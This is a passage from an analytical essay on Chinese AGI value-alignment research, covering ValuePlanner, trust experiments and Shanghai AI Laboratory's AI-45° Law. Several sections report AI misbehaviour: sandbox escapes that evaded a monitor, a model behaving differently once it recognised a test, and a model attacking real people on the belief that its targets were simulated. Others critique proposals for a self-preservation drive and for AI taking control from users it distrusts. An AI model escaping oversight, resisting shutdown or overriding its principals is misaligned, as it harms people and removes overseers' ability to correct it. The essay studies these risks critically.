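The household test most closely resembles the examples of the crying baby and the spilled coffee. Sun and colleagues gave 17 multimodal models (language models that also process images) a simulated body and a written goal. The models received views of the room from several angles, wrote out their reasoning and called functions such as "pick up". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 24.53. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.06 at choosing suitable gifts but only 3.75 at building with blocks.

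The testers set the goal in every one of these experiments, whether it is finding the paper balls, crossing the street or seating the guests. No agent has to look round a room and decide what needs doing. TongSIM supplies the varied physical and social world that Peng and colleagues wanted, but these experiments measure U and almost nothing of V.

### An agent that chooses how to spend its day

*Bridging Values and Behavior*, a BIGAI paper from April 2026 (Zhang, Wang and colleagues), describes ValuePlanner, which lets an agent choose what to do. The agent is a simulated person living alone in a TongSIM home with 94 objects. Most agents follow instructions, and some react to needs such as hunger. ValuePlanner has to choose when the agent is hungry, the room is a mess and nobody has told it which to deal with first.

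The values are based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who divided human motivation into ten basic values. Zhang and colleagues adapted these into seven: physiological security, environmental security, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. Stewardship combines care for others with rule-following, and in a home with no other occupants it means looking after the home itself. The researchers added enrichment to cover making small rituals of everyday activities. They left out power, tradition and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) because these can't be expressed in a home with one occupant.

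The agent tries to maximise its total gain in value over a sequence of actions τ:

ΔV(τ) = Σ_t wᵀ ΔV_t

For each step *t*, ΔV_t is a list of seven numbers that measure how much the action serves each value. The weights *w* represent the agent's persona, or how much each value matters to it. For example, suppose cleaning the kitchen gains 5 units of stewardship and playing a game gains 5 units of hedonism. An agent that weights stewardship at 0.9 and hedonism at 0.2 scores 4.5 for cleaning and 1.0 for the game, so it cleans. If the two weights were swapped, it would play the game. Repeating an action gains less each time, which should stop the agent from wiping the same table over and over.

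The agent deliberates using OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, which proposes a list of goals, such as a clean table. The same model, prompted as a critic, checks whether other goals would gain more value. After four rounds, a conventional planning program searches the 19 available actions for a sequence that will reach each goal. GPT-4.1 revises the rest of the list whenever the agent reaches a goal or the planner fails.

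Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four existing methods in ten scenarios. The scenarios paired each of five personas with two starting conditions, such as rested and full or exhausted and hungry. A version of GPT-5 scored the results.

| Method | Value gained | Match to the assigned persona | Kinds of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
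| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner gained about 43 per cent more value than the next best method and did a wider variety of things, but it was no better at acting in character. On persona match, which compares the agent's assigned priorities with those the evaluator inferred from its behaviour, ValuePlanner scored 0.80 and ReAct, which reasons one step at a time, scored 0.81. Most of ValuePlanner's lead in value seems to come from the critic. Without the critic, its value score fell to 12.42, barely ahead of the older methods.

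Using one OpenAI model to grade another on value definitions that both have in their prompts is somewhat circular. Zhang and colleagues checked the grades against human judgments. Thirteen participants compared pairs of runs, and their preferences correlated strongly with the evaluator's scores. In a second study, people did clearly better than chance at guessing the order of the agent's values from its actions.

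The experimenters chose the weights, which stay fixed. So the agent is autonomous in that it chooses its own tasks, but it can't choose or revise its priorities. This is a narrower and arguably safer kind of independence than Zhu's talk of TongTong's "own value system" suggests.

### The case against large language models

GPT-4.1's role in ValuePlanner is awkward for Zhu, who has long argued for a different route to general intelligence. Zhu says he and his colleagues pioneered the statistical approach to AI at American universities from the early 1990s. In his ICLR abstract, he calls that approach "large data for small tasks" and says he has advocated the reverse, "small data for large tasks", since 2010. The idea is that values can guide an agent through situations for which it has few examples, much as they guide a child.

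Peng and colleagues applied this criticism to the language models of 2023, which they described as statistical systems that had learned complex patterns from large amounts of data. They wrote that the models forgot things, failed some tests of common sense and had particular trouble with causal reasoning, which may require physically exploring the world. They considered fluent language only one aspect of thought. Above all, the models didn't generate their own tasks and were far from able to handle unexpected events in the physical world.

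Several of these weaknesses turned out to be limits of early models more than of the method. Phoenix Technology's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, so it does more than produce fluent prose. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while those the best earlier model in the tests could solve this way would take such a student about six. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers increasingly deploy AI systems as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy.

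ValuePlanner also weakens the claim about self-set tasks. With only a set of instructions, seven definitions and a list of weights, GPT-4.1, a year-old model when the paper appeared, chose goals for a simulated person. Language models may not do this unprompted, but the obstacle looks smaller than Peng and colleagues thought. The demonstration also relied on OpenAI having trained the model on an enormous amount of data, which is hard to reconcile with "small data".

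Zhu's case is stronger for physical tasks, where TongSIM's low scores support it. But Sun and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and didn't train them for the household tasks, so the results can't show how the models of late 2026 would do. The slogan is still fair as a complaint about efficiency, since children learn to tidy a room from far less data than these models are trained on, but it has been a much worse guide to what training on large amounts of data could achieve.

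### When an agent's drives conflict with people's

The obvious objection to BIGAI's programme is that an agent with its own drives may pursue them at people's expense. A machine that only follows instructions can also do great harm, but its designers haven't given it purposes of its own to defend.

BIGAI's writing supports this worry to some extent. *On the Emergence of Symmetrical Reality* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024), which Zhu also co-wrote, suggests three basic needs for AI agents that live alongside people: existence, the ability to interact, and trust and cooperation. Existence is the most fundamental, and an agent must take "every possible action" to maintain it unless doing so would violate AI ethics or other fundamental principles. The paper calls this an initial hypothesis and adds that some AI may have no needs at all. Still, building this need into a machine would give it a reason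 to resist being switched off, and would rely on "AI ethics" or those other principles to stop it from acting on that reason.

The same paper accepts that AI should remain "under control", but takes this to mean creating beneficial AI and instructing it to cooperate, without directly controlling its thoughts and actions. Its framework even requires that people not fully control what the AI does. This is much looser than Xi's "always under human control".

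As a safeguard, Peng and colleagues would build V on the same basic dimensions as human values. An agent with the right dimensions could then learn a particular person's preferences from limited interaction. That may well make learning easier, but people who share values still fight. Two passengers who both value survival can want the same seat in a lifeboat, and a "survival" dimension doesn't determine whose survival counts. The choice of dimensions matters too. ValuePlanner has no drive for power, which is reassuring, but it also has no universalism, and its version of care for others is about plants, objects and clean rooms. None of its seven values would refer directly to the welfare of a second person in the simulated home.

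The scenes in the Tong Test wouldn't reveal this, because the agent gives up nothing by moving a cup. In a more demanding scene, the baby might start crying just as the robot's battery runs low. The single number for values wouldn't help much, since it measures which kinds of need an agent can serve but not which it puts first.

BIGAI's other safeguard is outside the agent. Peng and colleagues call it essential to design independent systems that constrain the tasks an agent generates and the actions it takes, but they don't say how such systems would work. Their own argument suggests that designing them would be hard. If no finite set of rules can anticipate every situation in a home, none can anticipate every bad task an agent might invent there, and a constraining system with its own values and judgement would itself need constraining. Such systems could still help, because forbidding actions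 is easier than choosing them. A robot arm with a strict limit on its force will injure fewer people whatever task the agent sets itself, and a system can block anything doubtful without identifying the right action. But the agent would then often stand idle in the unexpected situations for which BIGAI wanted autonomy. Peng and colleagues also expect the outside systems to hold the agent to the values of human society rather than those of particular organisations, although some organisation would have to run the systems.

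Developers of language models already use outside constraints, and AISI's results are mixed. Its researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. According to Phoenix Technology, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was below 15 per cent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

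### Can a tester see an agent's values?

The Tong Test assumes that an agent which moves the cup in a test would also move it when nobody was looking. AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when somebody is monitoring them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its answers. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked these signs to a substantive choice it made. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

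An incident in July 2026 is more directly relevant because it concerned the difference between simulation and reality. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

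This partly vindicates BIGAI. Peng and colleagues were right to want tests of conduct, because asking Mythos 5 about harm would have given a much more favourable impression of it than watching what it did. But they run their test in a simulation, and an agent that recognises this has an excuse to act as if its actions have no real consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since an agent may be careful with the cup only because it has recognised the test. TongTong may be less prone to this for now because it has only operated in a simulated world, but the problem would arise when BIGAI moved such an agent into a robot.

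According to the 2023 blog post, a sufficiently powerful narrow AI could pass any test of this kind, so people would also need to know how the system works. BIGAI's approach helps with this because ValuePlanner's values are seven numbers that anyone with access can read, so a tester doesn't have to infer them from the system's behavior. But GPT-4.1 turns those numbers into goals, and the numbers don't show any dispositions it acquired in training.

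## How do the institutes think people come to trust a machine?

Peng and colleagues at BIGAI write that AGI can gain people's trust by aligning with human values. They divide this trust into two kinds. Trust in a machine's abilities means expecting it to do its tasks correctly and to cope with new ones. Trust in its values, which they consider more important, means expecting it to behave according to society's rules and morals. A person who shares a home with one of BIGAI's agents would need this second kind of trust to leave it alone with the baby, but would know less about its values than a professional tester does.

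The distinction is useful because people can have one kind of trust without the other. Parents may have complete faith in a teenage babysitter's intentions and doubt that she could deal with a fire. But the distinction also makes the claim about alignment look too broad. Alignment might well lead people to trust a machine's values, but they come to trust its abilities when it does tasks well, and a badly aligned machine can do tasks very well. Peng and colleagues offer no experiment to support the claim, though Zhu had already co-written an experimental study that is relevant to it.

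### A commander and three scouts

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer game in which robots have to work out what a person wants. The alignment is "bidirectional" because the robots learn the person's priorities while the person learns the robots' current estimate of those priorities. The researchers came from UCLA, UC San Diego, Peking University and BIGAI. Most of the work took place in California with American defence funding, and Zhu and two colleagues did part of the later analysis and writing in Beijing.

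The game has one human commander and three robot scouts, who must find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. Each tile stays hidden until a scout comes near it. The commander can't move the scouts or explore the map directly, but only the commander knows how much each of four goals matters: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The experimenters gave each commander one of seven "value functions", each a set of four percentages adding up to 100. Four of these had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one valued everything except resources. The scouts began by assuming 25 per cent for each goal.

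In each round of communication, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the scout revises its estimate of the commander's priorities and takes a new route without asking for approval. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule so that commanders couldn't steer the scouts by rejecting routes until they got the one they wanted.

The scouts always propose the plan they currently rate best. They might learn faster by asking about plans they are unsure of, but Yuan and colleagues feared that such questions would make the system look unreliable. Their choice also lets the commander see and correct misunderstandings, such as when all three scouts ignore suspicious devices that matter.

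### What the robots infer from a yes or no

The scouts interpret an answer in two steps. The first takes it literally, on the assumption that a commander is more likely to accept a plan that serves the valued goals. In a slightly simplified form, the probability of acceptance is:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ θ·Δf))

Here θ is the scouts' current list of four weights, and Δf lists how much more progress the team can expect toward each goal with the plan than without it. The product θ·Δf multiplies each weight by the matching gain and adds up the results. The number β₁ represents how consistently the commander chooses the better option.

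As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a scout proposes a detour that would gain 2 units of device investigation and lose 1 unit of time, and let β₁ be 4. With all weights at 0.25, θ·Δf is 0.25 and the scouts estimate a 73 per cent chance that the commander will accept. If the commander rejects the detour, the scouts look for weights that make a rejection more likely. With 0.1 for devices and 0.4 for time, θ·Δf falls to −0.2 and the chance of acceptance to 31 per cent, so the scouts move their estimate of the weights towards these values.

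The second step asks why the commander gave this answer and not another. Yuan and colleagues compare it to hearing someone express a liking for warm coffee. The listener infers that the speaker doesn't want it hot, because the speaker could have chosen the word "hot". With three proposals, the commander has eight possible combinations of yes and no. The scouts assume that the commander is trying to teach them and has picked the combination that will move their estimate closest to the truth. The full update is:

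θ_new = θ + η g(m) + 2β₂η² (g(m) − E[g])

g(m) is the direction in which the literal meaning of the answer pushes the weights, and η is the size of the step. E[g] is the average push over all eight combinations, weighted by how likely the commander was to choose each one, and β₂ represents how carefully the commander picks the most instructive answer. The last term therefore emphasizes whatever distinguishes the actual answer from its alternatives. If all eight combinations would have pushed the weights the same way, the term is zero, because the commander's choice among them revealed nothing. After each update, the system makes sure the weights are still positive and add up to 1.

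### How well did they understand each other?

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned students to three groups. The scouts used the same learning method in every group but explained themselves differently in each. The researchers report results for 135 people, 45 in each group, after excluding 19 who failed attention checks and 13 whose alignment scores were outliers. Excluding people for extreme scores on the outcome being measured tends to make results look more consistent.

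| Group | What the scouts showed | Average length of game | Correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities | When the commander's picture of the scouts settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | The planned routes | 20.8 minutes | 0.2 | No improvement during the game |
| Brief explanation | Also one sentence on each plan's benefit | 22.5 minutes | 0.4 | Three-quarters of the way through |
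| Full explanation | Also the plan's costs and changes in the scouts' estimate | 32.3 minutes | 0.5 | Halfway through |

The scouts' own estimates settled about a quarter of the way through the game. Explanations helped the scouts because commanders who knew the reason for a plan gave more informative answers. Full explanations did not help the scouts significantly more than brief ones, but they gave commanders a better picture of what the scouts had learned. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders were too busy to use the extra detail in their answers, or didn't need it because they had only eight possible answers.

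The correlations are Kendall's rank correlation, usually written τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four goals make six pairs. Ignoring ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Suppose the true order of importance is time, devices, exploration, resources, and the scouts estimate time, exploration, resources, devices. They correctly put time above the other three goals and exploration above resources, but they wrongly put devices below exploration and resources. Four pairs are right and two are wrong, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1, complete reversal gives −1, and random guessing averages 0.

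The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 60 per cent of pairs, 0.4 to 70 per cent and 0.5 to 75 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The scouts with full explanations therefore got about four and a half pairs right out of six, against three by chance. This is approximate because some of the assigned value functions contained ties. Yuan and colleagues write that scouts in all groups correctly ranked "at least 60%" of the goals' importance, which presumably rests on the same conversion and is less impressive than it sounds, since it is only ten percentage points above chance.

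Kendall's τ also doesn't measure how much more one goal matters than another. Scouts that gave time a weight of 28 per cent and the other goals slightly less could score as well as scouts that correctly gave it 70 per cent, as long as they ranked the goals in the same order. So the experiment shows robots learning someone's priorities only roughly, though even that is impressive from about 16 rounds of yes-or-no answers.

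### Better alignment, no more trust

Every five rounds, the researchers also asked commanders how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to do harm. The answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. The explanations had helped the scouts understand their commanders' priorities and the commanders understand the scouts, but they had no detectable effect on trust.

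Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that trust depends on many things, including whether a robot seems socially intelligent, and a short game may not change that impression. The other is that the scouts were certain to reach the destination and unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake on the way, so people in every group had good reason to trust them.

The second explanation is more convincing, but it is awkward for BIGAI because it implies that the commanders trusted the scouts for their ability to finish the job and that better alignment added little. Another, simpler possibility is that the values weren't the commanders' own. A student told to put time first loses nothing personally when a robot stops to pick up gold bricks. People may hardly begin to trust a machine's values until they have something at stake.

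The result shows that alignment can improve noticeably without a measurable gain in trust, so Peng and colleagues needed to say when they expect one to lead to the other. It doesn't refute the claim that alignment earns trust, because the researchers changed the explanations directly and alignment only indirectly, and groups of 45 could easily miss a small effect. The experiment also didn't establish that better alignment made the team more successful, a question that Yuan and colleagues left for future work.

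BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, a news article on the institute's website about the experiment, leaves out the finding that trust hadn't changed. It describes the results as remarkable, reports how quickly the robots and people came to understand each other, and passes on the researchers' hope that the approach will increase trust in robots and smart assistants.

### When alignment does raise trust

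Stronger evidence for BIGAI's claim comes from the United States. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier researchers had assumed, without checking, that aligning a robot with its user benefits the team. They had 24 University of Michigan students search 40 simulated sites for threats. At each site, an automated adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot, which protected the soldier's health but added about 15 seconds, and the student made the final decision. Each student completed three missions, each with a different kind of adviser.

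| | Ignored the student's priorities | Learned them but kept its own | Learned and adopted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust and in recommendations followed were significant, but the difference in performance was not. The students still thought they had performed better with the adviser that adopted their priorities.

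Several features of this study may explain why trust rose in it but not in the scouts game. The students stated their own preferences between health and time and could compare three advisers, whereas each commander met only one kind of scout. A bad recommendation could also visibly injure the soldier.

Simulations by Bhat and colleagues suggest that the level of risk strongly affects trust. When threats were rare, simulated people kept trusting an adviser with different priorities, but they lost trust in it when threats were common. Trust was also low when the person and the adviser were both extremely cautious, even though their priorities were well aligned. The adviser kept recommending the armoured robot, often no threat appeared, and the person judged the advice by the time it had wasted. Part of this result is built into the simulations, because their rules raise trust whenever a recommendation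 serves the simulated person's priorities at least as well as the alternative would have.

A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In its simulated trials, a robot that misjudged its partner's attitude to risk seemed less trustworthy and lost trust over time. The evidence is still limited, though. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), which had people label pictures of human values alongside two robots, noted that little was known about how value alignment affects people's decisions.

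### Should the machine trust the person?

Chinese psychologists have since extended the two-way idea from values to trust. They mostly work at universities rather than at the AGI institutes, but they also consider the prospect of machines as partners. *Human-AI mutual trust in the era of artificial general intelligence* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, treats a person and an AI as equal parties, each of which can trust or distrust the other.

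Qi and colleagues model trust between people and AI as a loop with three stages. Each side starts with a general disposition to trust and any past experience. During the interaction, each assesses the other, itself and the situation. Each then either relies on the other or keeps control, and the outcome updates its trust for the next round. For now, designers set an AI's initial disposition by deciding how far it should defer to users. Qi and colleagues expect the dispositions of later systems to depend less on these initial settings.

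Their main example is driving. A car that detects a tired or distracted driver should trust the driver less and take over, while a car that detects a fault in its own systems should hand control back. "Trust" here amounts to an estimate of someone's reliability that determines who is in charge. This is sensible when a driver has fallen asleep. But Qi and colleagues also want the AI to monitor the user's emotions, values and moral level. A household agent that took control because it rated its owner's morals as poor would be very different from a car taking over from a sleeping driver, and hard to reconcile with the official demand for ultimate human control.

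Xie and Zhou (2025) write in *Bidirectional Human-Machine Trust in Emerging Human-Machine Relationships* that nobody can yet determine whether AI really trusts people, but that its behaviour can still signal trust. Their model moves from a general disposition to trust, through perceived trust, to trusting behaviour. The middle stage is new and includes a person's sense of being trusted by the machine. They measure this by rewording questionnaires from workplace research, so that an item about a manager's trust becomes something like "I believe the intelligent machine trusts my decisions".

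According to Xie and Zhou, an earlier study by Xie and others found that people felt distrusted when a self-driving car or other AI rejected their suggestions, and became less willing to use it. A machine that ought to refuse some requests, such as BIGAI's robot with the scissors, may therefore lose the user's goodwill even when it is right to refuse. Xie and Zhou review 134 papers and acknowledge that most work on machines' trust in people is still theoretical, with few systematic experiments.

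In the most recent follow-up, *The dynamics of human trust in AI*, Song and Hu (2026) separate "instrumental trust" from "value trust" and develop a questionnaire to measure both. Their distinction closely resembles the one in the Tong Test. Measuring the two kinds separately could make BIGAI's claim much easier to test, because a single question about confidence, like the one in the scouts game, can't show which kind of trust a person has in mind. Song and Hu are mainly interested in how the two kinds change over time and affect creativity at work.

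Researchers close to the institutes have continued to link alignment with trustworthiness. Jin and Liu, who belong to Zeng Yi's superalignment laboratory, wrote *由“心”及“智”* (2025) with some funding from the state key laboratory for general AI. They recommend building psychological mechanisms, including ones for motivation and moral decisions, into AI systems, and expect this to make the systems more trustworthy (*kexin*). This differs from the Tong Test's claim about winning people's trust and is more defensible, because a well-aligned machine deserves more trust, other things being equal, whether or not people trust it.

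### Trust that matches the machine

Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches how reliable the system is. People who trust a machine too much stop checking it, and people who trust it too little ignore good advice. Qi and colleagues give an example of each from driving, in which one driver stops monitoring an automated car entirely and another disregards its help when tired. They treat appropriate trust as the ideal, so even their theory of mutual trust doesn't imply that more trust is better.

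Trusting an AI system more can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a doctor reads 80 per cent of scans correctly without help, and follows an AI system's reading on half of them, chosen at random. If the system is right 70 per cent of the time, overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If the doctor comes to trust the system more and follows it on 90 per cent of scans, accuracy falls to 71 per cent. With a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same increase in trust would raise accuracy from 87.5 to 93.5 per cent. A questionnaire that measured only the doctor's trust would show the same improvement in both cases. The doctor would do better in either case by recognising which scans the system was likely to misread.

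People often misjudge how far to trust a machine. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), an experiment with 80 participants, the robots varied in competence and in attentiveness to the person. About 30 per cent of those who worked with an incompetent, inattentive robot still reported high trust in its judgement. One reasoned that it was probably right because it was "very technological". About the same share of those who worked with a highly competent robot did not report high trust. The paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", suggests that a manufacturer could raise trust by making a robot more attentive, without making it more competent.

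The Michigan study raises a similar worry about alignment. Students followed about seven more recommendations per mission when the adviser adopted their priorities, but their performance didn't improve significantly. Bhat and colleagues think this is because the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and the adviser had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. Such an adviser is pleasant to work with and saves some effort, but if it reliably agrees with its user, it won't catch the user's mistakes. Bhat and colleagues warn that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task.

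Whether trust was well calibrated in the scouts experiment depends on what commanders were trusting the scouts to do. The scouts that gave no explanations understood their commanders less well than the others did, so they deserved less trust in that respect, but commanders didn't trust them measurably less. All the scouts deserved about the same trust to reach the destination. The more useful result for safety is that full explanations gave commanders a more accurate picture of what the robots had learned. Someone who can see that a robot has misunderstood has a chance to correct it, and may reasonably trust it less.

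Trust in values is much harder to calibrate than trust in abilities. A doctor can count a system's misread scans, but an agent may behave well for years before it meets the first situation in which its values differ from its owner's. In *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, Wang and Liu of Xi'an Jiaotong University's school of Marxism doubt that people trust AI in the full sense. They argue that people merely rely on a system because they expect it to perform. When people can't see how the system works and project feelings onto it, this reliance can turn into a false sense of security. Wang and Liu's remedy is "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to human values and moral reasons and that an identifiable person answer for what it does.

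Xie and Zhou write that feeling trusted by a machine also affects whether people use their final control over it, including the power to switch it off. They see this as a reason to design machines that convey trust in their users, since people who feel distrusted become defensive and may give up a useful system. But the same design would make people slower to switch off a machine that was about to do harm.

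## How does Shanghai AI Laboratory tie safety to capability?

Shanghai AI Laboratory is more concerned with whether a machine's safety has kept up with its abilities than with how users feel about it. In December 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, and three colleagues proposed a rule for this called the AI-45° Law. One of the colleagues, Wang Yingchun, later wrote for the internet regulator's website about TC260's framework.

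Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards AI-45° Law* that safety and capability should ideally improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, progress would then follow a diagonal. They think AI has fallen far below this line, and they call the result "crippled AI", meaning powerful but fragile systems whose developers add safety measures only after finding faults. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, finds only some of them, and guardrails often make a system less useful.

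This law is a rule for how AI should develop, not a description of how it does, and the paper says that developers are currently breaking it. The paper allows some departure from the diagonal "within a defined range" but doesn't define the range.

Two warning lines lie below the diagonal. The red line marks catastrophic risks. Yang and colleagues take their list of these risks from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The list covers autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The yellow line gives early warning. Models need only basic testing until their capabilities cross it, and stronger safeguards after that.

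*R²AI* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025), a later position paper that Zhou co-wrote, warns that rising above the diagonal, where safety exceeds what a model's abilities call for, "may unnecessarily stall innovation". This fits official policy, which asks for a balance between development and *anquan*. But losing some progress is a much less serious error than letting capability outrun safety, which could be irreversible.

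### What would have to be measured?

To test the law, someone would need a score for capability (C), a score for safety (S) and a reason to treat a point of one as equal to a point of the other. Only then does the diagonal mean anything:

ΔS / ΔC = 1

Yang and colleagues do not define their safety and capability scores, and they leave empirical validation to future work. The choice of scale can determine whether safety appears to lag behind capability. Suppose a new model answers 70 per cent of hard questions correctly, up from 60, and resists 95 per cent of attacks, up from 90. Measured in percentage points, safety lags, because it has risen by 5 points and capability by 10. Measured by the proportional reduction in failures, safety has improved twice as fast as capability, because the share of attacks that succeed has fallen by half, from 10 to 5 per cent, and the share of wrong answers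 by a quarter, from 40 to 30 per cent.

The law also needs a starting point, because a model far below the diagonal could improve at exactly 45 degrees for years and remain just as far below it.

A deeper problem is that the safety a system needs depends on what it can do. A strong model that agrees to one in a thousand requests for help with a weapon may be very dangerous, while a weak chatbot that agrees to all of them may do no harm because its help is useless, even though its safety score is far worse. The yellow line, as first described, handles this better than the diagonal, because a developer can decide which safeguards a dangerous ability requires without measuring ability and safety in the same units. The laboratory later worked out thresholds of this kind in its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. But Sun and colleagues redefine the yellow line as a warning that capability has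 begun to outpace safety, which again requires measuring the two in the same units.

### A ladder borrowed from Judea Pearl

The "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" is meant to show how to follow the direction the law sets. Yang and colleagues took the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions about cause and effect onto three rungs. The table's questions about a medicine are illustrations.

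| Pearl's rung | A question about a medicine | The laboratory's layer | Research that belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people who take it recover more often? | Approximate alignment | Fine-tuning on examples of good answers; making a model "unlearn" private or false data |
| Intervention | Would more people recover if doctors gave it to them? | Intervenable | Learning from human or AI feedback; supervising systems that are hard to check; studying and altering a model's internal workings |
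| Counterfactual | Would this patient have recovered without it? | Reflectable | Models that reconsider their own choices and values; models of the world that predict the effects of an action; explanations of what made the difference to a decision |

A model on the first layer learns human values as patterns in data. On the second, people can follow the model's reasoning and change it, in real time if necessary. On the third, the model reasons about what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and corrects itself. Several models might also check one another.

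The laboratory's layers match Pearl's rungs only loosely. Pearl's rungs differ in kind, because records of who took a medicine can't by themselves show what would happen if doctors gave it to everyone. The laboratory's layers sort techniques, and Yang and colleagues don't show a similar gap between them. They put reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings guide a model's training, on the second layer because people intervene in the process, but the model may still learn only a pattern of approved answers.

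*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Substack essay, makes a similar criticism. It questions why unlearning and RLHF are on different layers when both often amount to training a model out of unwanted behaviour. It also notes that supervising very capable systems and understanding their internal workings are still research goals more than usable techniques. The laboratory seems to have reconsidered at least its placement of RLHF. When Sun and colleagues expanded the three layers into five in 2025, they moved RLHF to the bottom layer, alongside ordinary fine-tuning. Their new top layer requires mathematical proof that a system's safety guarantees hold.

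### Five levels of trustworthiness

The ladder classifies methods, and Yang and colleagues have a separate scale for what a system must be trusted to do. A robot delivering medicines in a hospital can illustrate this scale.

| Level | What the system must show | What the hospital robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Accurate, consistent observation | Read a label correctly in poor light |
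| 2. Reasoning | Logical steps that people can follow and verify | Show a pharmacist how it worked out which patient needs which box |
| 3. Decision-making | Timely choices that fit human values, with explanations and room for people to step in | Stop when a patient stumbles into its path, and explain the delay |
| 4. Autonomy | Self-regulation while working independently, without drifting from its goals or ethical limits | Replan its round when a ward closes, without letting itself into a locked store |
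| 5. Collaboration | Clear rules and fair settlement of conflicts with people and other machines | Agree with a nurse and a second robot on who uses the lift first |

Each level builds on those below it, and the higher levels rely more on reflection. In 2024 Yang and colleagues placed most language models on the first level and an early version of OpenAI's o1 on the second, because o1 checked safety policies as part of its reasoning. Developers now give agents long tasks to carry out alone, which requires fourth-level trustworthiness, whether or not anyone has established that the agents meet the second level.

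The laboratory treats autonomy as something to be made trustworthy but, unlike BIGAI, doesn't make it part of the definition of intelligence. Sun and colleagues explicitly reject keeping AI as a tool with no goals of its own. They want systems to form "safety-aligned self-goals" under continual supervision, even though they cite the hypothesis that risk is most acute when a system combines intelligence, the power to act and goals of its own. As a safeguard, they would treat goal formation as a safety-critical process and test it adversarially, as they would any other such process.

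The fourth level of trustworthiness includes "self-improvement" among its mechanisms. This is in some tension with the red lines, which prohibit autonomous improvement. The two are compatible if people approve each improvement, but the description of the fourth level doesn't mention approval.

### SafeWork-R1 and its scores

The laboratory tried to put the law into practice in 2025. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a technical report by a large team with Zhou as scientific director, presents a model of that name and the training method behind it, SafeLadder. The team started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images, and trained it in four stages:

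1. Fine-tuning on long worked examples, many of them from more capable models, taught it to reason step by step.
2. Reinforcement learning improved its general ability, and then trained safety, values and general ability together. The team chose this order because models tend to forget their safety training when they go on to harder tasks, and because a more capable model understands risky requests better.
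3. A further round of reinforcement learning favoured shorter reasoning. Models often write out sensitive material on the way to a safe answer, and the team found that more concise reasoning improved safety.
4. The last stage taught the model to look things up and to report how confident it was in the answer.

Three other models, called verifiers, judged answers for safety, values and knowledge. In the second stage the reward was a weighted sum:

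R = w₁R_visual + w₂R_helpful + w₃R_format + w₄R_task

The four parts reward attention to the image, helpfulness, proper layout and success at the task, which includes being safe when the task is about safety. The team gave the weights comparable scales so that no part would dominate. Anyone who trains for several goals at once has to weight them somehow, but these weights may not be right for comparing safety with capability.

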